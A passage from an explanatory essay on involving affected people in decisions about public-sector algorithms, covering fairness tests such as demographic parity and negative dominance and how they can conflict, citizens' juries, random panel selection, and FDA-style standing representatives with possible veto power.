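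| Standing representatives | Agencies may consult too late or too briefly | Whom do the representatives speak for, and can they stop a system? |

In Curto and Comim's process, developers first identify everyone the system affects, and these stakeholders may conclude that nobody should build it. If the project continues, stakeholders agree on fairness goals, help design the system and give feedback after launch, while the developers publish the compromises they made. Because such an agreement could still produce discrimination, the results must at least satisfy demographic parity and a test called negative dominance. Under this test, for example, Black applicants should not make up the majority of those a recruiter rejects. Curto and Comim had not yet tried the process on a real system.

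This minimum standard would have ruled out the housing draw that excluded people with criminal records, but it can also require a worse result. Of the two invented models for allocating 70 flats, it permits only the one with demographic parity, which overlooked 20 people in urgent need. The model with equal error rates overlooked 15.

The two tests can contradict each other. Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants are Black, and the city houses 35 per cent of each group, which is 42 Black applicants and 28 others. Black applicants then make up 78 of the 130 rejections, or 60 per cent. To bring that down to half, the city would have to house 55 of the 120 Black applicants (46 per cent) and 15 of the 80 others (19 per cent), which violates demographic parity. The same conflict arises whenever the protected group makes up more than half of the applicants and the city has to reject some people. A minimum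 standard therefore needs a justification that fits the case, and affected people should be able to challenge it.

Social theory could supply such reasons. Amsterdam's model, for example, used the number of addresses on an applicant's file. One person may have many addresses because he is hiding income, and another because he could not find a stable home. A theory of this attribute would cover how common each explanation is and whether unfair treatment by landlords caused some of the moves. Applicants could provide much of this knowledge. But the model used 15 attributes, so the city would have needed 15 such theories and had to choose between them where they conflicted.

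Deliberation gives people time to hear these accounts and question them. Lin cites research in which moderators reduced the effect of unequal power within a panel and discussion helped people overcome individual biases. In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered how to trade accuracy against explainability in AI. Lin has doubts about the conditions around the discussion, including who chooses the questions and whether governments and companies follow only the advice they like.

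Random selection also often leaves out small groups. If 1 per cent of a city's residents are homeless, a random panel of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of including no homeless people (0.99 to the power of 20). Even a panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none. The city can reserve seats for them, in line with Young's argument for representing oppressed groups. If it reserved two of the 20 seats, those members could inform the others but could not outvote them.

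Standing representatives would have more time to learn how an agency works. Lenhart's model is the FDA's programme, which trains over 200 patient representatives and covers their travel and lost earnings. They advise on things such as how much risk patients will accept and what a drug trial should measure. Lenhart wants the US government to try something similar when it buys AI systems that make important decisions about people, and when it helps write technical standards for particular uses. The representatives would advise on acceptable error rates, what counts as an AI incident, and how people can contest a decision.

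Paying and training representatives partly answers Himmelreich's objection about resources, and involving them before a purchase lets them question whether the agency needs the system at all. Recruiting them would be harder than in medicine, because patients usually know they are taking a drug, while applicants may not know that an agency used a model to assess them. The FDA's patient representatives have complained that they cannot tell what effect they have on decisions, so Lenhart wants any pilot to measure representatives' influence.

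A few people would still have to speak for many. Lenhart hopes they will stay in contact with their communities, as many patient representatives do. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that the method of selection matters, since elections may produce representatives whom people accept, while lotteries may produce representatives who resemble them. Payment and long service could also change how representatives think. Like the employees who depended on their jobs, representatives who depend on an agency might come to see it as more legitimate.

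An agency could let the representatives veto a system instead of only advising on it. That would address the complaint about tokenism, but a veto could also leave a faulty existing process in place, as in Amsterdam. The representatives would need to compare the model's mistakes with the caseworkers' before voting, and they should also hear from people the caseworkers overlooked.
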